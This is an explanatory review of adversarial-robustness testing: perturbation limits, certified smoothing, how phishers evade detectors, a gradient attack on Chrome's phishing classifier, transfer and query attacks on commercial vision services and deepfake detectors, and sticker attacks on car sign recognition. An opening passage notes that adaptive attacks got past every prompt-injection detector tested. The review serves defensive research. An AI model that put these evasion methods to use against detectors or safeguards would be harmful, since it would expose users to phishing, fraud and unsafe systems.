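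Many real attackers also copy what they find online. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though adaptive attacks got past every detector they tested. How much protection this gives depends on the share of attacks that are adaptive. For example, if a defence lets through 2% of copied attacks and 96% of adaptive ones, the two figures for MetaSecAlign, and 1% of attacks are adaptive, about 2.9% of all attacks succeed, and a third of those are adaptive. If the share is 5%, about 6.7% succeed, and more than 70% of those are adaptive. The static score of 2% is close to the actual success rate in the first case but less than a third of it in the second. The share can also change quickly, because once someone publishes an attack that works, others can copy it.

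## Which changes a test allows and which ones attackers make

A stronger attack finds more of the failures that a test's rules allow, but it misses any that depend on changes the rules forbid. Real attackers don't have to follow those rules, and if they make changes outside the perturbation limit, even a perfectly measured robust accuracy may poorly predict how often they succeed.

### Measuring the size of a change

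A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Let δᵢ be the change to the *i*-th number. Most image tests put a limit on one of these quantities:

- The largest change to any single number, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The limit of 8/255 used for small colour images is of this kind.
- The total change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²), which is the straight-line distance between the two images. Squaring gives large changes extra weight.
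- The number of changed elements, ‖δ‖₀. The attacker may change each of them as much as the scale allows.

The measures can disagree widely about the same change. These are the values for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers:

| Change to the image | Largest change, in brightness steps of 1/255 | Total change | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number by 8 steps | 8 | 12.2 | 150,528 |
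| Every number in a 20 by 20 square by half the scale | 127.5 | 17.3 | 1,200 |
| One pixel from black to white | 255 | 1.7 | 3 |

A limit of 8 steps per number allows only the first change. A limit of 2 on the total allows only the single pixel, and a limit of 1% of the numbers allows the square and the pixel. None of the measures handles movement well, because shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can greatly change most of its numbers, though people would see the same picture.

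Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give several reasons why researchers adopted such limits. The limits apply to many kinds of system, make attacks easy to construct, and roughly match ideas about what people can perceive. They also let a program score thousands of images without human review, because a change too small to see can't alter the correct label. Evtimov and colleagues describe how these limits became the standard threat model for neural networks, although it remained unclear how that model applied to deployed systems.

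*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would face them. A rule that changes must be invisible rarely meets this standard. A phisher, for example, needs a web page that gets past the detector and persuades a visitor to type in a password. The page has to look trustworthy, but it doesn't have to match an earlier page pixel for pixel, and there may be no earlier page.

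### A guarantee made from random noise

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the output, so there is no need to search for stronger attacks within that limit. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label.

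The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. If *p* is above one half, no change with a total size below *r* can alter the result of the vote, where

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share *p* of a normal distribution below it. The formula is a special case of the one Cullen and colleagues give, which also uses the probability of the second most common label:

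$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

In the worst case, one other label gets all the remaining votes, so *p*₂ = 1 − *p*. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*) = −Φ⁻¹(*p*), the second formula reduces to the first.

The guarantee works because changing an image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the winning label can lose only a limited share of the votes. It loses votes fastest when the border between the two labels is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Even then, the image must shift by a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) before the vote is tied.

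Take σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *r* is about 0.64. How much that allows an attacker to do to a 224 by 224 colour image depends on how many numbers the attacker changes:

| Numbers changed, all by the same amount | Change to each at a total of 0.64, in brightness steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 163 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 150,528 (the whole image) | 0.42 |

If a change is spread evenly over the whole image, the guarantee covers less than half a brightness step per pixel value. Changing every value by one full step gives a total change of about 1.5, well outside the radius. A change of roughly that size made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. The smoothed classifier might still withstand such an attack, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

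More noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 128 brightness steps. If doubling σ to 1 lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius would shrink from 0.64 to 0.52. The number of copies also matters, because the tester has to estimate *p* from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5.

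RobustBench allows each number in an image of this size to change by up to 4 steps, which can add up to a total of 6.1. To certify a total change of 6.1 at σ = 0.5, the tester would have to show that *p* is within one part in 10³³ of 1, which would require more copies than anyone could feasibly test.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind and applied it to ImageNet photographs. The resulting classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% for total changes below 0.5, meaning that it labelled 49% of the test images correctly and was guaranteed to keep those labels under any change below that size. At the time, no other approach that gives such a guarantee had been shown to work on ImageNet.

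Other methods calculate the guarantee without sampling. Interval bound propagation takes the range of values each input number could have and calculates, layer by layer, the range of possible outputs. This avoids the small chance of error that comes with sampling, but it restricts the design of the network and needs a lot of memory. Smoothing works with almost any classifier but has to run it many times for each image.

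### Does certification make a system secure?

When a robustness score is certified, testers need not worry that someone will invent a better attack within the limit, as happened to most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. But the certificate does not cover changes outside the limit, and Cullen and colleagues argue that relying on it may even harm security.

They argue in part that an attacker can choose a different kind of change from the one the certificate covers, such as rotating the image instead of adjusting its brightness. Even among the standard limits, a guarantee for one gives only a weak guarantee for another. They prove a general rule for converting between limits. For an image with *d* numbers, a certificate for total changes up to *r* covers equal changes to every number only up to *r*/√*d*. This is how 0.64 became 0.42 of a brightness step. They add that current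 certificates are often too small to rule out invisible changes.

They also point out that a certificate doesn't mean the label is correct. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, it would certify every image with a radius of about 0.34, though it would be useless. An already attacked image can also receive a certificate for its wrong label. Without the correct answer, a deployed system can't distinguish a correct certified label from a wrong one, and an attacker who sees the certificates can use them to guide the search for a wrong label.

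Their larger worry is that a company hearing the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards, which would make certification what they call "security theater".

The best reply is that partial protection is better than none, which Cullen and colleagues accept. Their point about images that are already under attack is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a classifier labels the original image correctly with a certified radius of 0.64. Any change totalling less than 0.64 leaves the label correct. An attacker who wants a wrong label must make a larger change or start from an image that the classifier gets wrong or certifies with a smaller radius. Certified accuracy already excludes wrong labels and radii that are too small, so it is a valid lower bound on accuracy against attackers who stay within the limit, as long as the test images resemble those the classifier receives in deployment.

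A certificate that covers only tiny changes to an input is worth little if attackers have no reason to keep their changes tiny. This geometric objection is more serious than the fear that guarantees breed complacency. That fear is plausible, but its main support is a comparison with privacy guarantees, which companies have sometimes used as advertising.

### What phishers change

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords or card details. They are good evidence of what attackers do because machine-learning detectors have faced real phishers for years. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023), university researchers and practitioners from companies including Meta and Norton looked for cases in which attackers had used methods from academic research. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

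The researchers then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector in commercial use. The detector compared the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands' sites. In July 2022 alone, its results were uncertain for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and released screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

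The phishers used simple tricks such as blurring a logo or adding a pattern to the background. Apruzzese and colleagues note that attackers have known such techniques for decades. The researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. They found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

A new background can change a large part of a screenshot by far more than 8 brightness steps, so robust accuracy measured at 8/255 doesn't cover that change, however strong the attack in the test. The score could still help predict security if networks that withstand tiny changes also withstood new backgrounds, but someone would have to test that separately.

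The team also studied a 2021 evasion contest, for which the security company CUJO AI provided a detector that read a page's HTML code. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), participants had to alter phishing pages to get past the detector while keeping their appearance in a browser the same. This rule is closer to a phisher's real constraint than a limit on pixel changes, because participants could rewrite as much of the code as they liked as long as the page remained useful for phishing.

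The teams saw only the detector's outputs and tried to use as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Apruzzese and colleagues found that both had relied entirely on their knowledge of web pages and phishing. The winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the attack that used the fewest queries may have taken the most time. A phisher with little time might prefer the third-placed team's attack. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, none counted human effort and only three gave a cost in dollars.

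### A gradient attack on Chrome's classifier

The phishers in that study didn't appear to need gradients, but a phisher could use them against at least one major detector. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the image classifier that Google had added to Chrome. Chrome first checks a page's address against a blocklist. A simple statistical model then examines the address, code and wording, and the image classifier examines a screenshot shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels. The classifier produces 19 scores, one for a harmless page and 18 for different kinds of phishing.

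The classifier runs on the user's own computer, so anyone can extract it. The researchers extracted it and rebuilt it so that they could compute gradients. They first limited the change to each pixel to a few brightness steps, with stricter limits where visitors were likely to look, and relaxed these limits when the search got stuck. They then used a second calculation to transfer the changes from the tiny screenshot back to a working, full-size page.

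The researchers started with 135 real phishing pages that the classifier recognised, and got all 135 past it. Preparing a page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a computer with no graphics processor. Only 20 of the pages also needed changes to get past the statistical model.

The 100% success rate applies to these two models, not to Google's whole defence. The researchers ran the pages on a private server. They used a modified copy of Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is based on, because the normal version doesn't classify local pages. They didn't put the pages online, where Google could have added them to its blocklist or taken other action.

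They also showed 23 computer science students altered and original pages for five seconds each. The students correctly identified 34.0% of the altered pages and wrongly flagged 33.1% of the originals. These similar rates suggest that the changes were hard to see, but they aren't quite comparable, because an answer on an altered page counted as correct only if the student pointed to a changed area and to no unchanged ones. Some students may have sensed that something was wrong without finding the right place.

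Simple defences worked well against the existing altered pages. Filtering out fine noise allowed the classifier to recognise 92 of the 135 again. After retraining on 50 of the altered pages, it recognised all of the other 85. But these static tests didn't include new attacks on the filtered or retrained classifier, which could be much less robust against an adaptive attack.

The study supplies the realistic situation that *Motivating the Rules of the Game* asked for. Small changes make sense here because the phisher starts with a page that already deceives people and wants to keep its appearance. But phishers may not bother to make them. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Google's detector on the user's computer caught only 14% of real phishing. If that figure is typical, most phishers get past it without any special effort.

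### Whether altered pages still deceive people

A phishing page that evades a detector must still deceive visitors to succeed. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether such pages do so in two user studies. In the first, 235 people each judged 7 legitimate pages and 8 ordinary phishing pages. In the second, another 235 people judged 7 legitimate pages, 4 phishing pages that the researchers had altered, and 4 of the real evasive pages from 2022. The altered pages had all evaded a detector that the researchers had trained themselves, which caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages.

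| Kind of phishing page | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 51% |
| Altered by the researchers: new background image | 50% |
| Altered by the researchers: small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered by the researchers: password visible as typed | 56% |
| Altered by the researchers: spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |

The size of a change in pixels was a poor guide to how suspicious it made people. A new background alters a large part of the screen, yet participants recognised those pages as phishing no more often than unaltered ones. Only 4% of the comments that the researchers analysed on these pages mentioned the background. Spelling mistakes change few pixels, but participants recognised most of the pages that contained them. A limit on the total change would therefore forbid the new background but permit some spelling mistakes,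 even though the mistakes are much more likely to expose the phisher.

The real evasive pages were also easier to recognise than ordinary phishing, a statistically significant difference. The evasive tricks may not be the reason, because these pages came from a different source, covered fewer brands and may have been less well made. When participants explained their judgements of these pages, they mentioned wording and layout more often than logos.

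Even a clumsy change can help a phisher. An ordinary page has about a 2% chance of getting past the researchers' detector and then a 49% chance of deceiving a participant, so it succeeds about 1% of the time. Once past the detector, a page with spelling mistakes deceives a participant 15% of the time, and one with a new background 50%. Success may be more common outside the study, where nobody tells visitors to look for phishing. An earlier study by Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, didn't give that warning. But according to Yuan and colleagues, it had no unaltered phishing pages for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the alterations made people more suspicious.

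### Pages that the detector never sees

More recent field data suggest that many phishers avoid the classifier rather than try to fool it. With cloaking, a phishing site can show automated scanners a harmless page or an error and show the phishing page only to likely victims. A test that only changes pixels can't cover cloaking, whatever limit it sets, because the classifier never receives the phishing page.

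*PhishLumos* (2025) examined phishing addresses that Japan's national computer emergency response team had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated analysis services often failed to retrieve phishing content that human analysts had confirmed. Some failures may have had causes other than cloaking, such as sites already being offline. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied emails that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that recipients had reported. The researchers had to build a tool to get around the cloaking before they could analyse the pages. Their sample excludes emails that completely deceived their recipients, because nobody reported them.

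Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tried to design a robustness test that resembles what phishers do. Their detector, PhishLang, reads the parts of a page's code that matter most for phishing, such as forms, links and scripts. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it ran on a live stream of web addresses and found 25,796 phishing sites, many of which popular blocklists had missed. As a browser extension, it caught 91.4% of new phishing pages, more than twice the rate of the next best tool.

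The researchers tested robustness with 16 kinds of change to a page's code that left its layout intact. The detector withstood most of them from the start. The researchers then developed six fixes for the others and tested again. The second result is less informative than the first, because they had designed the fixes for the same attacks. Still, a high score on this test is more relevant to phishing than one at 8/255, since a phisher could make every change in it and still have a working page.

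### What outsiders can reach

The rules of a test also include what the attacker can see and how many attempts are allowed. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how much access outsiders had to their systems. Only 4.1% described a system in which outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs, the conditions for a white-box attack. The figure rose to 34.6% when outsiders only had to be able to submit inputs. A quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

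Query limits tended to be either strict or absent. Outsiders could make no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 15%, and unlimited queries in about another 15%. Most of the black-box attacks that the researchers compared with these answers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. Such attacks would also work against a system with no limit, but a limit below 100 queries would stop them.

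Real systems can also give an attacker very little feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter doesn't respond immediately, and a spammer may not know which layer blocked a message or whether a model was involved.

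White-box scores may matter for more than 4.1% of users, because the survey counted each respondent's system once, whether it had a hundred users or a billion. One classifier inside Chrome protects a vast number of people. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be greater. Their sample leaned towards Europe and North America. They didn't recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey is a weak guide to AI assistants.

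### What follows if nobody has seen a gradient attack

Some researchers conclude from this kind of evidence that tests based on gradients have little practical value. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument about systems that detect network intrusions. It cites the lack of any known intrusion in which an attacker used gradients to avoid detection, and describes most defences against such attacks as taking a lot of resources for little benefit. It also gives reasons that don't depend on whether anyone has looked for gradient attacks: outsiders can't see these models, can't easily query them, and can't change network traffic freely without breaking it.

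The lack of sightings is weaker evidence, because a harmful page or file that evades detection is labeled harmless, and nobody may look at it again. The experts received the 9,000 phishing pages from 2022 because the detector's classifications of them were uncertain. They would not have received a page altered so that the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, but they might have received one altered only until its score crossed the threshold, as in the attack on Chrome's classifier.

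Small samples can also miss gradient attacks. If 3% of evasive pages were made using gradients, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time, and the released pages weren't a random sample. If investigators could recognise only one gradient attack in ten, they would have the same chance of finding none even if the share were 30%. Apruzzese and colleagues call the task of recognising such attacks a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is almost impossible to provide, and ask for research into how to recognise them afterwards. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were of no use.

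Gradient attacks on phishing detectors are probably still rare, since simple tricks work and attackers have little reason to try anything more complicated. But even if no attacker computed a gradient, a gradient-based score could still be relevant, because an attacker might find the same changes by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a test of the file-type classifier in Gmail, assumes that an attacker without gradients would try random changes and keep the best.

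The perturbation limit is usually a bigger problem than the use of gradients. A random search that never changes a pixel by more than 8 steps would miss the blurred logos and new backgrounds, just as a gradient attack with the same limit does. A gradient attack that had to produce a working, convincing page could be very relevant to a detector whose model anyone can download.

The evidence on attackers' habits could also go out of date quickly. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. If detectors learn to recognise blurred logos and new backgrounds, attackers may turn next to gradient attacks. A gradient attack on Chrome's classifier took less than eleven minutes per page once researchers had built the software. That software took expertise to build, but if one phisher built it, others could reuse it.

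## What happens when the attacker cannot see the model

The gradient attack on Chrome's phishing classifier worked because anyone can extract that model from the browser. Most companies keep their models on their own servers, where outsiders can only send inputs and perhaps read the outputs. An outsider can still develop an attack using a different model and try it on the target, or learn from the target's answers to repeated attempts.

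### Building the attack on a substitute

A transfer attack is an attack built on one model and used against another. It has three steps:

1. The attacker obtains a substitute model, called a surrogate, that does a similar job. It can be a public model or one that the attacker trains.
2. The attacker runs a white-box attack such as PGD on the surrogate until the surrogate makes a mistake.
3. The attacker sends the altered input to the target, which may make the same mistake.

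The surrogate doesn't have to be a close copy of the target. For example, both could be weighted-sum models of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, with weights that all have the same size *m* but match in sign only 60% of the time. The attacker changes each of the *n* input numbers by ε in the direction that moves the surrogate's total the intended way. On the target, 60% of these changes move the total the intended way and 40% move it the opposite way, so the total moves by 0.2ε*mn*. That is a fifth of what a white-box attacker would achieve, but for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is still about 78 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

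Real networks are more complicated, and researchers disagree about why attacks transfer between them. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories. One is that networks that learn the same task draw similar borders between the classes. Another is that attacks transfer best when the two networks' gradients point in similar directions and the loss changes smoothly. The paper notes that most of the supporting experiments used large perturbation limits and networks with weak defences or none.

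### Learning from the target's answers

In a query attack, the attacker submits an altered input, looks at the output, adjusts the input and tries again. Some query attacks need the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final label. Query attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks, but they take time and the defender may notice them.

Query rate limits slow these attacks but don't necessarily stop them. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* reports that Microsoft's Azure Face service (2025) allows 20 requests a minute on its free plan and 10 a second by default on its paid plans. An attack that needs 10,000 queries would take over eight hours on the free plan and about 17 minutes on a paid one. A transfer attack may need only one submission, so rate limits offer no protection against it.

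Attackers can also combine the methods. An attack called BASES uses several surrogate models to craft its changes to the input, and uses the target's answers to decide how much weight to give each surrogate.

### When the surrogate differs from the target

An attacker who trains a surrogate has to guess how the defender trained the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied three things the attacker may get wrong: the source of the training data, the model's architecture and the balance between the classes. The attacker can be right or wrong about each, so there are eight cases, from a complete match to a complete mismatch.

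The researchers trained 72 image classifiers to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. They collected separate sets of images from Bing and Google, and used three architectures and four class balances, from 50:50 to 20:80. They ran nearly 13,000 tests with seven established attack algorithms and six simple edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square.

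Architecture made the biggest difference. The attack algorithms worked much better when the surrogate and the target shared an architecture, and often failed almost completely when they didn't. The source of the data had a smaller effect, which was visible in the tests on men and women but hardly at all in those on cats and dogs.

Class balance affected which mistakes an attacker could cause. In the test with men and women, when one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, the strongest attack easily disguised images of that class as the common one, but the reverse was very hard. Malware and hate speech are often the rare class, and attackers want to pass them off as the common one, so an average over both classes would understate the security risk.

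The simple edits beat the attack algorithms in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. An outsider without a good surrogate may do better by blurring an image than by computing gradients. However, the tasks were easy two-way choices, and the tests allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness steps. Attacks limited to the usual 8 steps may transfer less well.

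### Adversarial training against transferred attacks

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, repeated the experiment with nine ways of making the target more robust, in about 130,000 tests. In each case, altered images made up a fifth of the training data. The researchers measured the benefit as the relative fall in the attack success rate:

$$\text{Attack mitigation rate}=\frac{\text{success rate before}-\text{success rate after}}{\text{success rate before}}$$

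If training cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 15%, the mitigation rate is 75%. If the success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the mitigation rate is −50%, even though only one more attack in a hundred succeeds.

The most effective method generated new attacks throughout training and gradually made them larger. Against strong attacks on the bicycle and motorbike classifiers, its mitigation rate reached 96.69%. But in 20.53% of all tests, adversarial training made the target easier to attack, and the average mitigation rate in those tests was −35.89%.

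Most of this harm was small in absolute terms. Nearly three-quarters of the failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than about 20% of the time before the training. For the few failures against the strongest attacks, the average mitigation rate was only −2.72%. Failures were more common when the architectures differed. Those cases made up two-thirds of the tests but 81% of the failures, which implies a failure rate of about 25%, compared with about 11.5% when the architectures matched.

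Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same approach to a security task. They tested five detectors of manipulated faces against three attacks: FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also exploits frequency patterns in the image. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 9/255. All the detectors and surrogates were trained on one collection of faces, then tested on that collection and on an unfamiliar one made with a different face-swapping method.

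These are the average attack success rates for some of the training methods:

| Attacked images added to the training data | Same architecture, familiar faces | Different architecture, familiar faces | Same architecture, unfamiliar faces | Different architecture, unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| All three attacks, built on the same architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
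| All three attacks, built on all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| FPBA, built on several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

On familiar faces, every method greatly reduced the attacks' success rate. When the architectures matched, training on all three attacks cut it from 85.7% to 1.1%. When the architectures differed, building the training attacks on all five architectures worked best, cutting the rate from 68.7% to 6.2%. On unfamiliar faces, most methods raised the success rate. FGSM training, for example, raised it from 53.0% to 66.1%. The method in the last row gave the least protection in the first column and the most in the last column. A buyer who chose by the first column would therefore have rejected the best defence against the least informed attacker.

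The researchers built the test attacks on the original, undefended detectors, so the 1.1% is not a white-box result for the retrained ones. Marchiori and colleagues also built their attacks on undefended versions. An attacker who could see a retrained detector might do much better against it.

The success rates on unfamiliar faces include ordinary mistakes, because Serrano and colleagues counted every attacked image that a detector misclassified, even if it would have done so without the attack. On unaltered images, the detectors gave a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real face about 95% of the time for familiar faces, but only about 80% of the time for unfamiliar ones. A success rate near 50% therefore doesn't show how many errors the attack caused. Ordinary mistakes are less likely to explain the harm from FGSM training, because that training slightly improved the detectors'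 performance on unaltered, unfamiliar faces.

### Commercial image services

The average transfer attack on commercial image services worked fairly poorly in 2022. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) altered 200 photographs in 180 ways, varying the surrogate, training method and attack. They sent the 36,000 images to four services that label objects in pictures. On average, the attacks caused errors on 23.2% of images at Google, 19.3% at Baidu, 7.1% at Amazon and 6.4% at Alibaba's Aliyun.

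The four services had similar accuracy on ordinary images, so accuracy was a poor guide to their robustness. Their robustness ranking also changed with the attacker's goal. Aliyun was among the hardest to make misclassify an image at all, but among the easiest to push into the particular error the surrogate had made. The researchers advise against using these results to compare the companies, because the results depend on the chosen images and on which labels count as correct.

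Strong white-box attacks often transferred worse than simple ones. FGSM transferred better than PGD, perhaps because PGD's many steps exploit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The researchers also tried a method without gradients, changing every pixel value up or down at random by 0.1, about 25 brightness steps, until the surrogate made a mistake. This caused errors on 16.5% to 39.1% of images, depending on the service. In the deepfake tests, however, PGD transferred much better than FGSM. The best attack for an outsider therefore varies, so a test that uses only one attack can miss it.

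More recent attacks have done much better:

- *S4ST* (2024) tried to make services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu return a particular wrong label. This worked 69.6% of the time with one surrogate and 91.7% with several.
- *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports success rates of 86% on Baidu and 80% on Aliyun, although it used only 50 images.
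- *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. One existing attack reduced their average accuracy from 60.3% to 22.9%, and the new attack reduced it further.

These results don't show that the services became weaker. Mao and colleagues averaged over good and bad attacks, which is roughly what an inexperienced attacker could expect, whereas the newer studies highlight their best methods. The studies also count successes differently. *S4ST* counts an attack as successful if the wrong label appears anywhere in the service's list, even if the right one is there too. Results for a single service also vary, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found Google's service much harder to fool than academic models.

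The choice of attack can change which of two services scores higher. In the test of the four Chinese companies, Alibaba's service kept 44.8% accuracy under an older attack, compared with 25.0% for Huawei's. Under a newer attack, Alibaba's kept 25.3% and Huawei's kept 34.2%.

Transfer attacks also work on current chatbots. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded altered pictures through the chatbots' ordinary web pages, and in one example three chatbots described a panda as a dog. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also reports attacks on leading commercial models, but warns that its success rates may not apply to other models or applications.

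### Traffic signs that cars remember

An attack that fools a model doesn't always fool the product that contains it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 that read traffic signs. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a camera, and built each attack on two surrogate models. They then drove the cars past altered STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on an empty rooftop car park.

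Some cars could read only one of the two signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The researchers ran each combination three times. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two combinations hid the STOP sign from the same car in every run, and the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' developers had transferred them between academic models.

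The earlier results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% fooled one car every time. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional successes, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three.

The success rate is low partly because some cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work every time the car could memorise it, whereas an attack that makes the car see a false sign has to work only once.

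Wang and colleagues turned this into a measure of success against the whole system. Let *d* be the distance at which the car normally detects a sign, *v* its speed and *t* the time it needs to memorise one. The car then has *d*/(*vt*) chances to memorise the sign. The tester divides the distance into *n* equal stretches and measures the attack's success rate *f*ᵢ in each. The success rates against the system are

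$$\text{Hiding a real sign}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

$$\text{Showing a false sign}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, detects signs from 30 metres away and needs half a second to memorise one. It has six chances to memorise a sign, one in each five-metre stretch. In white-box tests, the hiding attack RP₂ had success rates of 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% in the six stretches, starting with the one nearest the sign. The average is 56.8%, but the attack must succeed in every stretch to keep the sign hidden, and multiplying the six rates gives 0.65%. If the car needs a full second to memorise a sign, it has three chances, and the attack's overall success rate rises to 8.1%.

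The same calculation for all three attacks gives these results. The last column is the researchers' own average over several speeds and memorising times:

| Hiding attack | Average over the six stretches | With six chances | With three chances | Average by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 0.65% | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 39.0% | 62.4% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 0.08% | 2.8% | 5.2% |

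Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. If successes tend to occur together, the attack will succeed more often than the product of the rates. But with one chance in each stretch, its overall success rate can't exceed its lowest rate in any single stretch, which is 10% for RP₂.

Memory explains only part of the results from the real cars. The car that the attacks fooled had memory, and the car without memory withstood every attack. When the researchers transferred the attacks to six academic models, the average success rate was 39.1%. Accounting for memory reduced this to 12.6%, still about twice the rate on the real cars. That calculation assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph, but the test cars drove at 5 mph, which gave them more time to memorise each sign, so the hiding attacks might work somewhat more often at normal speeds.

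Memory also changes which attack is more dangerous. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that shows false ones. In white-box tests of the model alone, the hiding version succeeded about three times as often as the other. With memory accounted for, the hiding version succeeded 45.1% of the time and the false-sign version 87.6%.

For the same reason, the same improvement in a model can affect the system very differently depending on the attacker's goal. Suppose a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 70% on each of five attempts. The probability of hiding a real sign falls from 59% to 17%, while the probability of showing a false one only falls from almost 100% to 99.8%.

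### White-box scores as forecasts of attacks by outsiders

For an undefended model, a white-box score usually overstates the risk from outsiders, by an amount that varies widely. In the tests on deepfake detectors, PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time with full access and 89.8% when the attacker had the same data but a different architecture, so keeping the model secret would have given little protection. Against the four cars, secrecy and the surrounding system together stopped most attacks. Without testing its product, a company can't assume that it is more like the cars than the detectors.

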